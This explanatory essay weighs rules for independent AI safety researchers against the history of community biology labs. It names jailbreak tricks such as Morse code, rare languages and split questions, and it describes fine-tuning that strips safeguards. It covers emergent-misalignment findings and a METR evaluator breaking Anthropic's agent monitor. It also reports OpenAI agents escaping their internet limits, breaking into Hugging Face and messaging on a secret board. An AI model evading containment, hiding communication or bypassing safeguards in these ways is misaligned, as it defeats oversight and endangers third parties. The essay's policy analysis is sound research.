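# Rules for independent and amateur AI safety researchers, with lessons from community biology labs

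## Independent AI researchers and community biology labs

Independent AI researchers study how AI models behave and fail, and are not affiliated with a university, company or institute. Some live on grants. Others work unpaid in their spare time, and only they are amateurs. The two activities that matter most for writing rules are probing and fine-tuning. Probing means sending a model inputs and studying its outputs, including attempts to make it misbehave. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, which changes its behaviour.

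Biology had a similar group more than a decade earlier. In 2008, people who did biology outside professional institutions began to organise under the name DIYbio (do-it-yourself biology). From 2010 they opened community labs, which are shared laboratories outside universities and companies that members of the public can join. They had dealt with codes of conduct, project screening and regulators well before people began fine-tuning chatbots at home. Their record is a precedent for rules on independent AI research, though an imperfect one, because AI models differ from bacteria in ways that matter for the rules.

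### What an outsider can do with a model

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers, and everyone else sends requests to them under the developer's terms. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them. People often call such models "open source", but this is usually wrong because, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and the data.

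Several levels lie between the two extremes. The levels and examples below follow that report's scheme, and the middle column adds what each level means for a researcher.

| What the developer offers | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| An app or website | Probe by hand, one conversation at a time | Midjourney v7 |
| A programming interface (API) | Probe with scripts that send thousands of inputs | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
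| Fine-tuning through the API | Train the model on new data without ever holding the weights | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| The weights | Run the model privately, examine its internal workings, fine-tune it, remove its safeguards, pass on copies | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code | All of that, and trace behaviour back to the training data | BLOOM (BigScience) |

Professionals call organised probing "red teaming". The working definition in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) is structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities, typically in controlled environments and with the developer's collaboration. Independent researchers mostly work without that collaboration, using ordinary customer accounts. Some of the known methods are very simple, such as writing a forbidden request in Morse code, translating it into a language rare in the training data, or splitting it into harmless-looking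 questions across separate conversations. The leading models now resist most of these methods, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but people keep finding new ones.

This traffic looks to the developer much like that of someone who actually wants the forbidden answer. Developers watch for signs of malicious use and cut off the accounts responsible, and the same report acknowledges that this can accidentally hinder safety research.

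Fine-tuning begins with a finished model. The researcher prepares a set of examples, often questions paired with the desired answers, and a training program adjusts the weights in small steps until the model's outputs resemble the examples. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so fine-tuning makes model-building possible for people who could never afford that. However, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a study in which well-meaning users unintentionally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it.

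Until recently, outsiders could fine-tune some closed models too, by uploading examples to the developer. OpenAI is now ending this option. According to its notice to developers, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job could not start one after 7 May 2026. On 2 July, it extended the restriction to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, after which nobody can, according to an OpenAI e-mail that a customer posted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Outsiders who want to study what fine-tuning does to an OpenAI model will then be able to use only the company's open-weight releases.

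Open-weight models are a reasonable substitute for closed ones in research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that they are only several months behind the best closed models and lists ease of study among their benefits. The international report's estimate of the gap was slightly wider, at less than a year. But a finding about an open-weight model may not hold for the closed product that millions of people use, so someone has to test that product directly.

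### Who these researchers are and who pays them

Nobody appears to have counted independent AI researchers. One of the few figures comes from MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four rounds, and 29% of the 72 who replied were "conducting alignment research independently". That is about 21 people. The programme is highly selective and fewer than half of the alumni replied, so the figure is weak evidence about the wider population. Still, some people end up working alone even with a respected credential. One of them called the life "incredibly grueling and lonesome", and another had found short-term grants too stressful to continue.

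Independent research is probably a stage for many people. MATS reports that it has had 446 fellows over four years and that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. A fellow has a mentor and an organisation for a few months, then loses both unless a job follows. Far more people want a place than get one, and some of those turned away will do the research anyway. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a roughly twentyfold rise in applications over three years, and an unsigned analysis of MATS admissions counts about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for summer 2026.

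Funding for independent AI safety researchers is small by the standards of the AI industry. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that backed early and speculative projects, made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in 2026, according to its parent, EA Funds. The average grant was roughly $42,000, though some went to organisations. The fund's departing manager, in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, lists grants to individuals among the kinds that were legally complex for the charity that housed the fund.

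Other funders still take applications from people without an institution. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page describes a successor fund that typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000, though it began with only about $1 million. Lightcone Commons, a new platform that pools money from several donors, expected to pay out $15 million to $25 million in its first round. The Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* programme awards around $5 million a year.

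Training programmes also pay researchers, but only while the programme runs. For autumn 2026, MATS offered fellows $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing. The computing allowance gives some idea of what ambitious experiments cost someone who has to rent the machines alone. People with day jobs can join SPAR, a part-time remote programme that listed more than 130 three-month projects in spring 2026. Developers have also begun to pay outsiders. OpenAI (2026) announced a fellowship for external researchers that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Its fellows are not OpenAI employees in the ordinary sense, but anyone writing a rule for "independent" researchers would have to decide whether it covers them.

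### Amateur biology and its laboratories

Kuiken, in *The Global “DIYbio” Community*, dates the first "official" DIYbio meeting in the United States to May 2008 and the first American community labs to December 2010. The movement grew out of synthetic biology, which treats genes as parts for engineering, and *DIY-Bio* gives much of the credit to iGEM, an international student competition in that field. Falling prices and simpler procedures also helped, as *Make your own laboratory* explains. The United States had six labs when the movement drafted its codes of conduct in 2011. Five years later, the movement's main website listed 35 local groups in the United States and Canada, 26 in Europe and 11 elsewhere.

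Community labs tend to be modest. The Biochemical Society's *DIY Biology* describes the London Biohackspace as having recycled equipment and a converted pasty oven for growing cultures. Members of community labs identify species from their DNA, tinker with yeast, build cheap instruments and make art. Many are not beginners. Erikainen (2022), in *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio*, cites surveys in which people with advanced degrees are over-represented and a quarter of participants are students.

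Community biology labs follow two classifications from professional biology, one for organisms and one for containment. Biologists sort organisms into four risk groups according to the harm they can do to people. Baker's yeast and harmless laboratory strains of the bacterium *E. coli* belong to group 1, *Salmonella* to group 2, the tuberculosis bacterium to group 3 and the Ebola virus to group 4. Containment, the precautions that keep an organism from spreading, also has four levels, which Americans call biosafety levels. At level 1 people work on an open bench and wash their hands, while at level 4 they may wear sealed suits with their own air supply. The risk group usually indicates the level needed, but a procedure that throws droplets into the air may require more protection than the organism alone would.

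Most community labs limit members to biosafety level 1 work, although *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* names one in California that allows level 2, which covers moderate hazards. Labs also usually require members to submit proposed experiments to a safety committee. BioCurious, in Sunnyvale, California, asks for advance notice of every reagent brought into the building and requires genetically modified material to stay in the lab where it was developed.

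### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Independent AI researchers and community biologists both work outside ordinary oversight, because societies supervise research largely through institutions. A university requires its staff to submit biomedical studies to an ethics board, but a person working in a garage has no such board. Erikainen notes that governance frameworks built for institutional science are not always easy to adapt to do-it-yourself biology.

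Outside testing of AI has the same gap. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators in their labs with "employee-like" privileges. But according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), outside testing still depends on the goodwill of a few companies, and developers have reportedly restricted what evaluators may see and demanded very fast results. If established organisations get such terms, a person with no organisation has very little bargaining power.

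Amateur biology and independent AI research also raise similar fears. Some scholars worried that DIYbio would help bioterrorists, or that hobbyists would release harmful organisms by accident. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that biohacking tools might let anybody with basic training kill millions. Defenders answered that trained members bring professional safety habits with them. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* adds that even rudimentary experiments depend on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice rather than from written protocols, and that amateurs struggled because they lacked it.

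That last answer does not apply well to AI, because most of the skill that fine-tuning takes can be put into a script that the next person only has to run. Someone who downloads a model that another person has modified only needs to know how to run it.

Amateur biologists also have to buy DNA, reagents and equipment and find a room to work in, which gives suppliers, landlords and safety committees a chance to ask questions or refuse. A person can fine-tune an open-weight model without anyone's approval, because the model is free to download and they can use their own computer or rent one by the hour.

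The most serious difference is that mistakes in AI research can be harder to undo. Once a developer or researcher publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a real barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere. The publisher also cannot make anyone install a corrected version. In biology, the strains that level 1 labs favour mostly do poorly outside the lab, and a lab can destroy its cultures at the end of a project, although an organism that establishes itself in the wild may be just as hard to get back. A model file works equally well years later and anywhere in the world, so any rule about a dangerous modified model has to take effect before the model leaves the researcher's computer.

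The same abundance of copies can also reduce the risk that a single experiment adds. If thousands of people already have a model with its safeguards removed, one more copy may add almost none. Policy writers use the term marginal risk for the harm an activity adds beyond what is already possible. It is a sensible measure with a known weakness, since many small additions, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one.

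Research on closed models can be controlled more tightly than amateur biology. No company owns yeast or monitors every experiment an amateur does with it, but the developer of a closed model can log every prompt and suspend any account. The developer therefore has more control than any biosafety officer, and it has a conflict of interest because the researcher's findings may embarrass it.

AI models also have no equivalent of biology's risk groups. Biologists largely agree on which group an organism belongs to, but each AI developer grades its models on its own scale, and fine-tuning can change a model's behavior after it has been graded.

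### Three cases

Three invented people, none with an employer in the field, show how differently these facts fall.

**Case A** is a nurse who tests a public chatbot in the evenings, unpaid. She suspects that it gives dangerous medical advice when questions are worded a certain way, so she asks hundreds of variations of questions about overdoses and drug combinations and records which ones get past its refusals. She has an ordinary subscription and accepted the developer's terms without reading them. The developer can see everything she types, and she has no institutional affiliation to show that she means well.

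**Case B** is a freelance web programmer living on a six-month grant. He downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on a few thousand examples of one narrow kind of bad advice, then tests whether its behaviour has changed on subjects the examples didn't cover. In regulatory terms he is a downstream modifier, someone who changes a model that another party built. He needs no one's permission to start. The hard decision is whether to publish the altered weights, which he wants to do so that others can check his result.

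**Case C** is a self-taught security tester between jobs. She wants to test whether the safeguards on a model with strong hacking abilities can withstand attempts to bypass them. The developer offers the model only through vetted access, so she must pass a check before she can begin, but the application form asks for an institution and a work e-mail address, and she has neither. If the developer approves the wrong person, an attacker gets the model. If it rejects everyone like her, only people it chose itself will test the safeguards.

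## Weighing what outside research finds against what it risks

A government or company that protects outside AI research accepts some risk in order to learn about flaws. This makes sense only if outsiders find things that developers miss, and if their work gives attackers little that they could not already get. Most of the evidence on the first point concerns small research organisations, and most of the evidence on the second concerns criminals. Very little concerns people who work alone.

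### Why developers' own testing falls short

The fullest official argument for outside testing is in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by academics whom California's governor asked for advice in 2024. They argue that developers cannot fully understand the risks of a technology this new and this quickly adopted. Hiring contractors helps only partly, because contractors depend on the developer for payment. People without that dependence have three advantages, which the report calls scale, diversity and independence.

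The number of testers matters because a chatbot accepts any text, and nobody can list in advance the inputs that will make it fail, so people have to find them by trying. The California report puts the number of people willing to do this in the thousands, far more than any developer employs for it. Willing testers are not necessarily skilled, though, and a crowd also produces many worthless flaw reports.

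The case for diversity is that developers' staff come from a narrow range of places and backgrounds, often very different from those of the people a faulty model harms most. The nurse in Case A knows how a frightened patient words a question about an overdose, and a software engineer may never think of that wording.

Independence matters once someone finds a flaw, because a developer can keep an embarrassing result to itself. Developers disclose rather little. In a 2024 index, 14 of them averaged 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about the measures taken against those risks. The California report's evidence that companies hide bad findings comes from other industries, such as oil, so for AI this remains a reasonable suspicion.

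The same report also points out that flaws often carry over from one model to another, so a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat several. An outsider who publishes or shares the finding can help every affected developer, while a company that discovers it privately may fix only its own product.

These are arguments about what outsiders could contribute. To see what they do contribute, one has to look at particular findings.

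### What outsiders have found

The best-known example is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley and colleagues. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with an undisclosed security hole. The researchers then asked the altered model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile to people or to their interests. In some, the model said AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers to the same questions.

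The team trained two comparison models to narrow down the cause. One, trained on secure code, behaved normally. So did the other, trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The effect therefore appeared when the examples showed an assistant quietly harming its user, not merely when they contained insecure code. The 20% figure applies to questions that the team chose, so it is weak evidence of how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use. The finding still mattered to any company that sold fine-tuning, because a customer could damage a model's general behaviour with data on one narrow subject.

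Other teams soon extended the result. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. They got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and saw the effect even in models with half a billion parameters, small enough for a home computer. This is close to what the programmer in Case B wants to do. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI's own researchers identified a pattern inside GPT-4o that largely controlled the behaviour, and found that a few hundred harmless examples could restore a damaged model. Outsiders could not have examined GPT-4o this way because they did not have its weights, but their earlier finding gave OpenAI the reason to look. They had made that finding through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which the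 company is now closing.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in March 2026 in which one employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic. The evaluator attacked part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. This is probably the most direct evidence that competent developers miss problems, though the number of vulnerabilities doesn't show how serious they were.

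The other case followed an accident in 2026, when OpenAI's agents got around the limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the live systems of the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Thousands of agents took part and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit, worked at OpenAI for six days to find out what had happened, and their organisations published an analysis separate from OpenAI's.

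Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and that there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The public got a second account of a serious incident, but it still depended on what OpenAI chose to provide.

How much of this work came from people with no institution?

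| Work | Affiliations | People with no institution |
|---|---|---|
| *Emergent Misalignment* | Truthful AI, Center on Long-Term Risk, UK AI Security Institute, and universities in London, Warsaw, Toronto and Berkeley | 1 of 8 authors |
| Pilot at Anthropic | METR | None (1 evaluator) |
| Investigation at OpenAI | METR, Redwood Research | None (3 investigators) |

The one exception is Nathan Labenz, whom the paper lists as independent. Three cases are too few to generalise from, and choosing famous findings probably favours organisations with money and contacts. Still, anyone who cites these cases to justify protecting independent researchers is mostly citing the work of small non-profits and universities. An unaffiliated person could hardly have done the two investigations, which depended on a company granting access. But the emergent misalignment experiments needed a modest dataset, some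 money for computing and a good question, all of which a person without an employer can have.

### How people misuse modified models

Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards as well as reveal how they fail, and models without safeguards already circulate. In April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives tried some. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026) reproduces Dana Nickel's Politico report on the demonstration. Presenters from a Department of Homeland Security research centre that studies terrorists' use of technology brought several American and foreign models, whose names they concealed.

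In the centre's own research, users asked two models to plan an attack on a public celebration in Washington. The model with its safeguards in place refused, while the one whose refusal mechanism had been switched off gave step-by-step instructions. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Another member, Andy Ogles, was struck by how much of this was available "off-the-shelf". Members told Axios that the session had made regulating AI feel more urgent (*OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, 2026).

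The demonstration showed that such models exist, are easy to get and will answer, but not that their answers would work or go beyond what a patient person could find with a search engine. A politician's whereabouts are often public knowledge, and a model can answer a question about nuclear weapons without supplying a usable design, let alone the material to build one.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that helps organisations resist hacking, has evidence from real attacks. It published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* in November 2026, after what it called "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC attributed the rise to attackers combining widely available hacking software with either cheap, capable open models or access to closed models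 bought from illegal resellers. The attacks became faster, cheaper and more persistent. However, they exploited old weaknesses, and the NCSC said that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

The hacking software in that account was originally built for red teaming, but criminals ended up using it. Publishing such tools can therefore do real harm, and anyone writing rules for outside research should take that seriously. The reference to resellers means that criminals can get access to a model even when its weights are secret. The NCSC did not say how many attacks relied on each route, or how many of the open models had been modified.

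Developers cannot fill this gap either. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, commenting on Anthropic's misuse reports, points out that the company can see only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say that powerful open-weight models are implicated in many misuse incidents, but this does not establish whether the attackers would have failed without them.

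### The marginal-risk test

That last question is the one marginal risk is meant to answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a procedure for it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They wrote it for the release of open-weight models, but it can be applied to a single research project with little change:

1. **Name the threat.** Say who might do what to whom. "Misuse" is too vague to assess.
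2. **Establish the existing risk.** Ask how easily that person could do the same thing today, with search engines, other models or ordinary tools.
3. **Establish the existing defences.** These may be spam filters, software updates or controls on dangerous materials.
4. **Look for evidence of an addition.** Compare what the attacker can do with the new model or finding and without it.
5. **Ask how easily defenders can adapt.** A software company can issue an update within days, but developing a vaccine takes much longer.
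6. **State the assumptions.** Write down what the conclusion depends on, so that others can dispute it and someone can revise it later.

Many public warnings stop after the first step. The House demonstration presented a threat and a model's answer, but it had no comparison group attempting the same task without the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues reviewed the research on open models in early 2024 and found it generally insufficient to establish the marginal risk. Models have become far more capable since then, so any reassurance from that period is out of date, but the procedure still applies.

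In Case A, the plausible threat is that somebody uses the nurse's wordings to get information about a fatal overdose. Anyone with a subscription can already ask the chatbot the same questions, and pharmacology references contain much of the information. The developer can also see her conversations and correct the model, so her testing adds almost no risk. Publishing the exact wordings that worked would add a little risk until the developer fixes the problem, which justifies delaying the list but not forbidding the testing. She could also be wrong about what counts as dangerous advice, but a mistaken report would waste time without helping anyone cause harm.

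**Case B.** The programmer's altered model endangers almost nobody while it stays on his own computer. The risk of publishing it depends on the model he started from. If that was an older model, and versions without safeguards are already easy to download, an attacker has no use for another version that gives bad advice. The main danger is then that someone installs it without knowing what it is, and a clear warning on the download page removes much of that danger. If he started from a very capable model released last week, and his training happened to remove its safeguards as well, his might be the first such copy in circulation, and he could not recall it. The experiment passes the test with the older model but may fail it with the new one, so he should check what else his training changed before he publishes anything.

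**Case C.** The threat is that the developer admits an attacker who poses as a security tester. The existing risk depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. A false tester would gain something like half a year's advantage, or less if resellers already offer the same model. That advantage is substantial because defenders need those months to repair their systems. However, the developer can log everything a tester does and end the access at any moment. An honest tester who shows that the safeguards fail also protects everyone whom the next false tester would have attacked. The risk of admitting the wrong person justifies a careful check, but not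 a request for a university e-mail address, which is weak evidence of honesty.

When officials apply the test case by case, small additions to risk pile up, because each published model raises the baseline for judging the next. They can partly correct for this by asking what would happen if everyone in the programmer's position published, and by asking again when a much stronger open-weight model appears.

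### The dispute over open weights

Whether people like the programmer can work at all depends on a larger argument about open-weight models. It broke out in July 2026 after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Reports suggested that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using such models. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as jointly warning Washington about powerful open-weight models. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, said this kind of scrutiny could become regulatory capture, with safety rules that mainly protect the largest firms from competition.

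Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), followed two days later. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), it had 235 signatories by 2 August. They included Nvidia, Google, Meta and, after some delay, OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) called Anthropic the only leading AI developer that declined to sign.

The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers' to find and repair weaknesses, and that open weights let many more people examine a model and improve its safeguards. It adds that closed models can also be stolen or misused, or can fail in ways no outsider can detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White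 House technology adviser, made a similar case for research, telling Axios that losing access to the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". His concern is reasonable, because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the most forceful case for restriction, though he opposes a ban. In a statement published by Anthropic, he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He adds that a ban that applied to American businesses would not stop the people he worries about, since criminals are unlikely to be running legitimate businesses. But he doubts that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he says, a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with common materials, while the defence would take years. He wants all sufficiently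 capable models, open or closed, to pass mandatory safety tests before release, with an exemption for weaker ones such as those from start-ups and universities.

Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on. Their arguments therefore have to hold up without an assumption of good faith. The arguments overlap a good deal, and neither side wants a ban, but they disagree about when the government should step in. The letter asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants testing to come first.

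Amodei has the better argument on this point for the most capable models, because by the time anyone has demonstrated the harm, the released weights cannot be recalled. The letter's case is stronger for less capable models and in computer security, where the NCSC's experience suggests that defenders already know most of the remedies but have not applied them. Martin reports, however, that one of the NCSC's chief technologists expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Filtering training data may make it less dangerous to release weights. Bengio and colleagues identify it as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove, since a model that never learned the dangerous material cannot easily be made to reveal it.

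The immediate result, by 5 August, was a White House plan for only a voluntary review of advanced models, with lower-cost open ones exempt (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). The exemption suits independent researchers, who mostly use such models. But cost is a doubtful guide to danger, because the attackers the NCSC describes also prefer cheap models.

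### What a rule-maker can and cannot estimate

A rule-maker can estimate rough ranges for some of the quantities that matter. One is the lead of closed models over open ones, which Bengio and colleagues put at 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. This lead indicates how long a restriction on access to a closed model can be expected to matter, and an agency can update the figure with every major release. A rule-maker can also say with some confidence that ordinary probing of a public chatbot adds very little risk, which is enough to justify protecting the nurse in Case A without waiting for better data.

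The value of independent researchers as a group is much harder to estimate. Developers receive reports from outsiders, but the evidence here doesn't show how many valid reports came from people without an institution, or how many of the flaws they reported would soon have been found by the developer anyway. The risk is also hard to estimate, because nobody yet knows what share of AI-assisted attacks used a modified open model, or whether any of those models began as somebody's research. No AI-assisted biological attacks are on record, so that risk has to be estimated from tests of what models can do.

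Some of these gaps would be easy to close. A law that protects outside testers could require large developers to publish each year how many valid flaw reports they received and how many came from unaffiliated people. Agencies that investigate cyberattacks could record which model the attacker used, whether someone had modified it and how the attacker got it. A legislature deciding whether to keep the protection would learn more from two or three years of these figures than from another demonstration.

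## What regulation did to amateur biologists

Few governments wrote rules specifically for amateur biologists. Most applied laws made for universities and drug companies, and in one American case prosecutors used fraud statutes. These laws burden amateurs to very different degrees. How much harm they prevented is harder to establish, because serious accidents in amateur biology seem to have been rare under both strict and lenient systems.

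### Registered premises in Europe

The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) governs the "contained use" of genetically modified micro-organisms, which means making, growing, storing, moving or destroying them behind some kind of barrier. It applies to any "natural or legal person" responsible for the work, so a hobbyist has the same duties as a university. Before starting, that person must assess the risk and place the work in one of four classes. If the class is in doubt, the stricter precautions apply until there is enough evidence to relax them.

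| Class | Risk | When work may start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | After the user notifies the authority of the premises; later class 1 work needs no new notice |
| 2 | Low | 45 days after the notice, or at once if the premises already have clearance for class 2 or higher |
| 3 and 4 | Moderate and high | Only with the authority's written consent, which it must give or refuse within 45 or 90 days |

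Most community labs do only class 1 work, so the directive requires one notice to the authority, a risk assessment and a file of records. The authority can still ask for changes or stop the work if it finds the precautions unsuitable.

Germany implements the directive through its Genetic Engineering Act, *Gesetz zur Regelung der Gentechnik* (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, 1990). The Act allows genetic engineering only in a "genetic engineering facility", even at safety level 1, which covers work that there is no scientific reason to consider risky. According to guidance from the state of Saxony, a single laboratory room can qualify if it has specific containment measures.

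To open a level 1 facility, the operator sends the state authority a written notice with the following contents:

- the address and the operator's name
- the name of a project leader, with proof of that person's expertise
- the name of a biosafety officer, again with proof of expertise
- a general description of the facility and of the planned work
- a summary of the risk assessment
- the arrangements for waste and waste water.

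Work may begin as soon as the authority receives the notice. A private person can be the operator, but amateurs will find the second and third items difficult. The Act defines a project leader as someone who directs the work as part of their professional duties, so on a literal reading an unpaid hobbyist cannot be one, however skilled. A group of amateurs therefore has to find a professional willing to lead the project, as well as a suitable room. An organisation can manage this without being a research institute. *Liste der Standorte gentechnischer Anlagen in Bayern* (2026), the register of such facilities published by LGL, the Bavarian health and food safety authority, includes a secondary school in Würzburg.

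People working alone have found the system harder to deal with. Rüdiger Trojok, who set up a home laboratory in Berlin, regularly telephoned officials to ask which techniques were legal, according to a profile by EMBL, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. Trojok gave the example of making bacteria produce green fluorescent protein, a glowing marker, as something relatively safe and long understood. Jonathan Ferooz, a Belgian amateur, described getting permission for much the same experiment as "a fight with the authorities". He was writing in a forum thread that ukitel (2017) opened under the title *Were the DIY CRISPR kits contaminated?*

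Other European countries require less paperwork. DECHEMA's *Stärkung des Biotechnologie-Standorts Deutschland durch Entbürokratisierung des Gentechnikrechts* (2025) lists Denmark, the Netherlands and Britain among seven countries that do not require the detailed records of level 1 experiments that Germany requires. In some of these countries, a lab registers once and the authorities only recommend that it keep notes, which can go in an ordinary laboratory notebook. A community lab in Copenhagen or Amsterdam still has to register, but it should spend much less time on paperwork than one in Munich.

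BASF, Bayer and most of Germany's large biology associations signed the statement from DECHEMA, a German society for chemical engineering and biotechnology. They say that about 70% of the country's nearly 7,000 facilities work at level 1, and that no accident directly connected with genetic engineering has been documented in a level 1 lab anywhere in the world. The signatories would save money if the rules changed, and the precautions may partly explain the clean record. Their proposal would drop much of the record-keeping but keep the requirements for recognised premises and qualified project leaders, so even these critics are not asking for genetic engineering at home. Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft, an association of research centres, made a similar request in *Modifizierte Regelungen für den Betrieb gentechnischer Anlagen nach Sicherheitsstufe S1* (2025), whose entry in parliament's lobby register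 was still current in July 2026.

Rules about premises would work badly for AI. The programmer in Case B may rent a computer in a data centre that he will never visit, and an inspector would learn nothing from seeing his flat. The notice that takes effect on receipt is the part worth copying, because it gives an authority a record and a chance to object without making anyone wait. Independent AI researchers, though, would have to describe the model and the planned training on the form, rather than name a professional supervisor.

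### The German warning and the contaminated kits

The best-known test of the German rules involved a mail-order kit for editing genes at home. The Odin, an American company run by the biohacker Josiah Zayner, raised more than $70,000 from the public in autumn 2015 to develop it, according to *Germany launches a legal battle against the DIYbio CRISPR-Cas9 kit* (Chardronnet, 2017). The kit used CRISPR, a method of cutting DNA at a chosen point. Buyers altered one gene in a supposedly harmless strain of *E. coli* so that the bacteria could grow despite an antibiotic that would normally stop them.

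German officials met in November 2016 to discuss such kits, a spokesperson for the federal consumer protection office told Gizmodo. The government published a warning on 25 January 2017, according to Renewable Carbon's *Biokits with Do-It-Yourself genetic engineering could involve a criminal act*. A state authority's version, Regierungspräsidien Baden-Württemberg's *Gentechnik mit Biologiebaukästen*, is still available. It says that experiments in the cellar may be educational and exciting, but that anyone who uses a kit to make genetically modified organisms outside a registered facility risks a fine of up to €50,000. Releasing such organisms can lead to up to three years in prison.

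Both figures match the Genetic Engineering Act, but the warning simplifies it. People can be fined for careless violations as well as intentional ones. The prison term applies to release without a permit, and the Act defines release as deliberately putting organisms into the environment, so an accidental spill is less clearly covered than the warning might suggest. The warning also omits a harsher penalty of three months to five years in prison for anyone who endangers another person's life or health by working outside a facility.

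Greenpeace (2017) asked state authorities whether using a kit counted as genetic engineering. The authority in Düsseldorf said it undoubtedly did. The one in Hamburg agreed and added that the work was presumably level 1, the legal category for work with no expected risk. An amateur could therefore be fined €50,000 for doing such work at home. It is unclear whether any kit user ever paid such a fine.

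On 24 March 2017, two months after the warning, the Bavarian authority LGL announced a different danger. It had tested two of the company's kits, ordered in November 2016 and March 2017, and found bacteria that should not have been there. In *Risk related to the use of ‘do-it-yourself’ CRISPR-associated gene engineering kit* (2017), the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) lists them as *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, *Enterobacter* species and *Enterococcus faecalis*. All three belong to risk group 2. They commonly live in healthy people's intestines but can cause severe infections in hospital patients, and some of those in the kits were resistant to several antibiotics.

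The discovery also meant that a buyer could break the law just by storing an unopened kit. Trojok had bought one to show at a public event in Munich. He told EMBL he knew that "it was legal to own it, but not to use it". But the bacteria found in the two kits count as pathogens under Germany's Infection Protection Act, and ECDC notes that importing or storing them requires a permit.

ECDC judged the risk of infection to be low for healthy users, because the experiment involved no needles or other sharp tools, but higher for people with weakened immune systems. It judged the kits' contribution to antibiotic resistance in Europe to be marginal. The agency first wrote that Germany had "prohibited" imports of the kit, then corrected this to "restricted" five months later.

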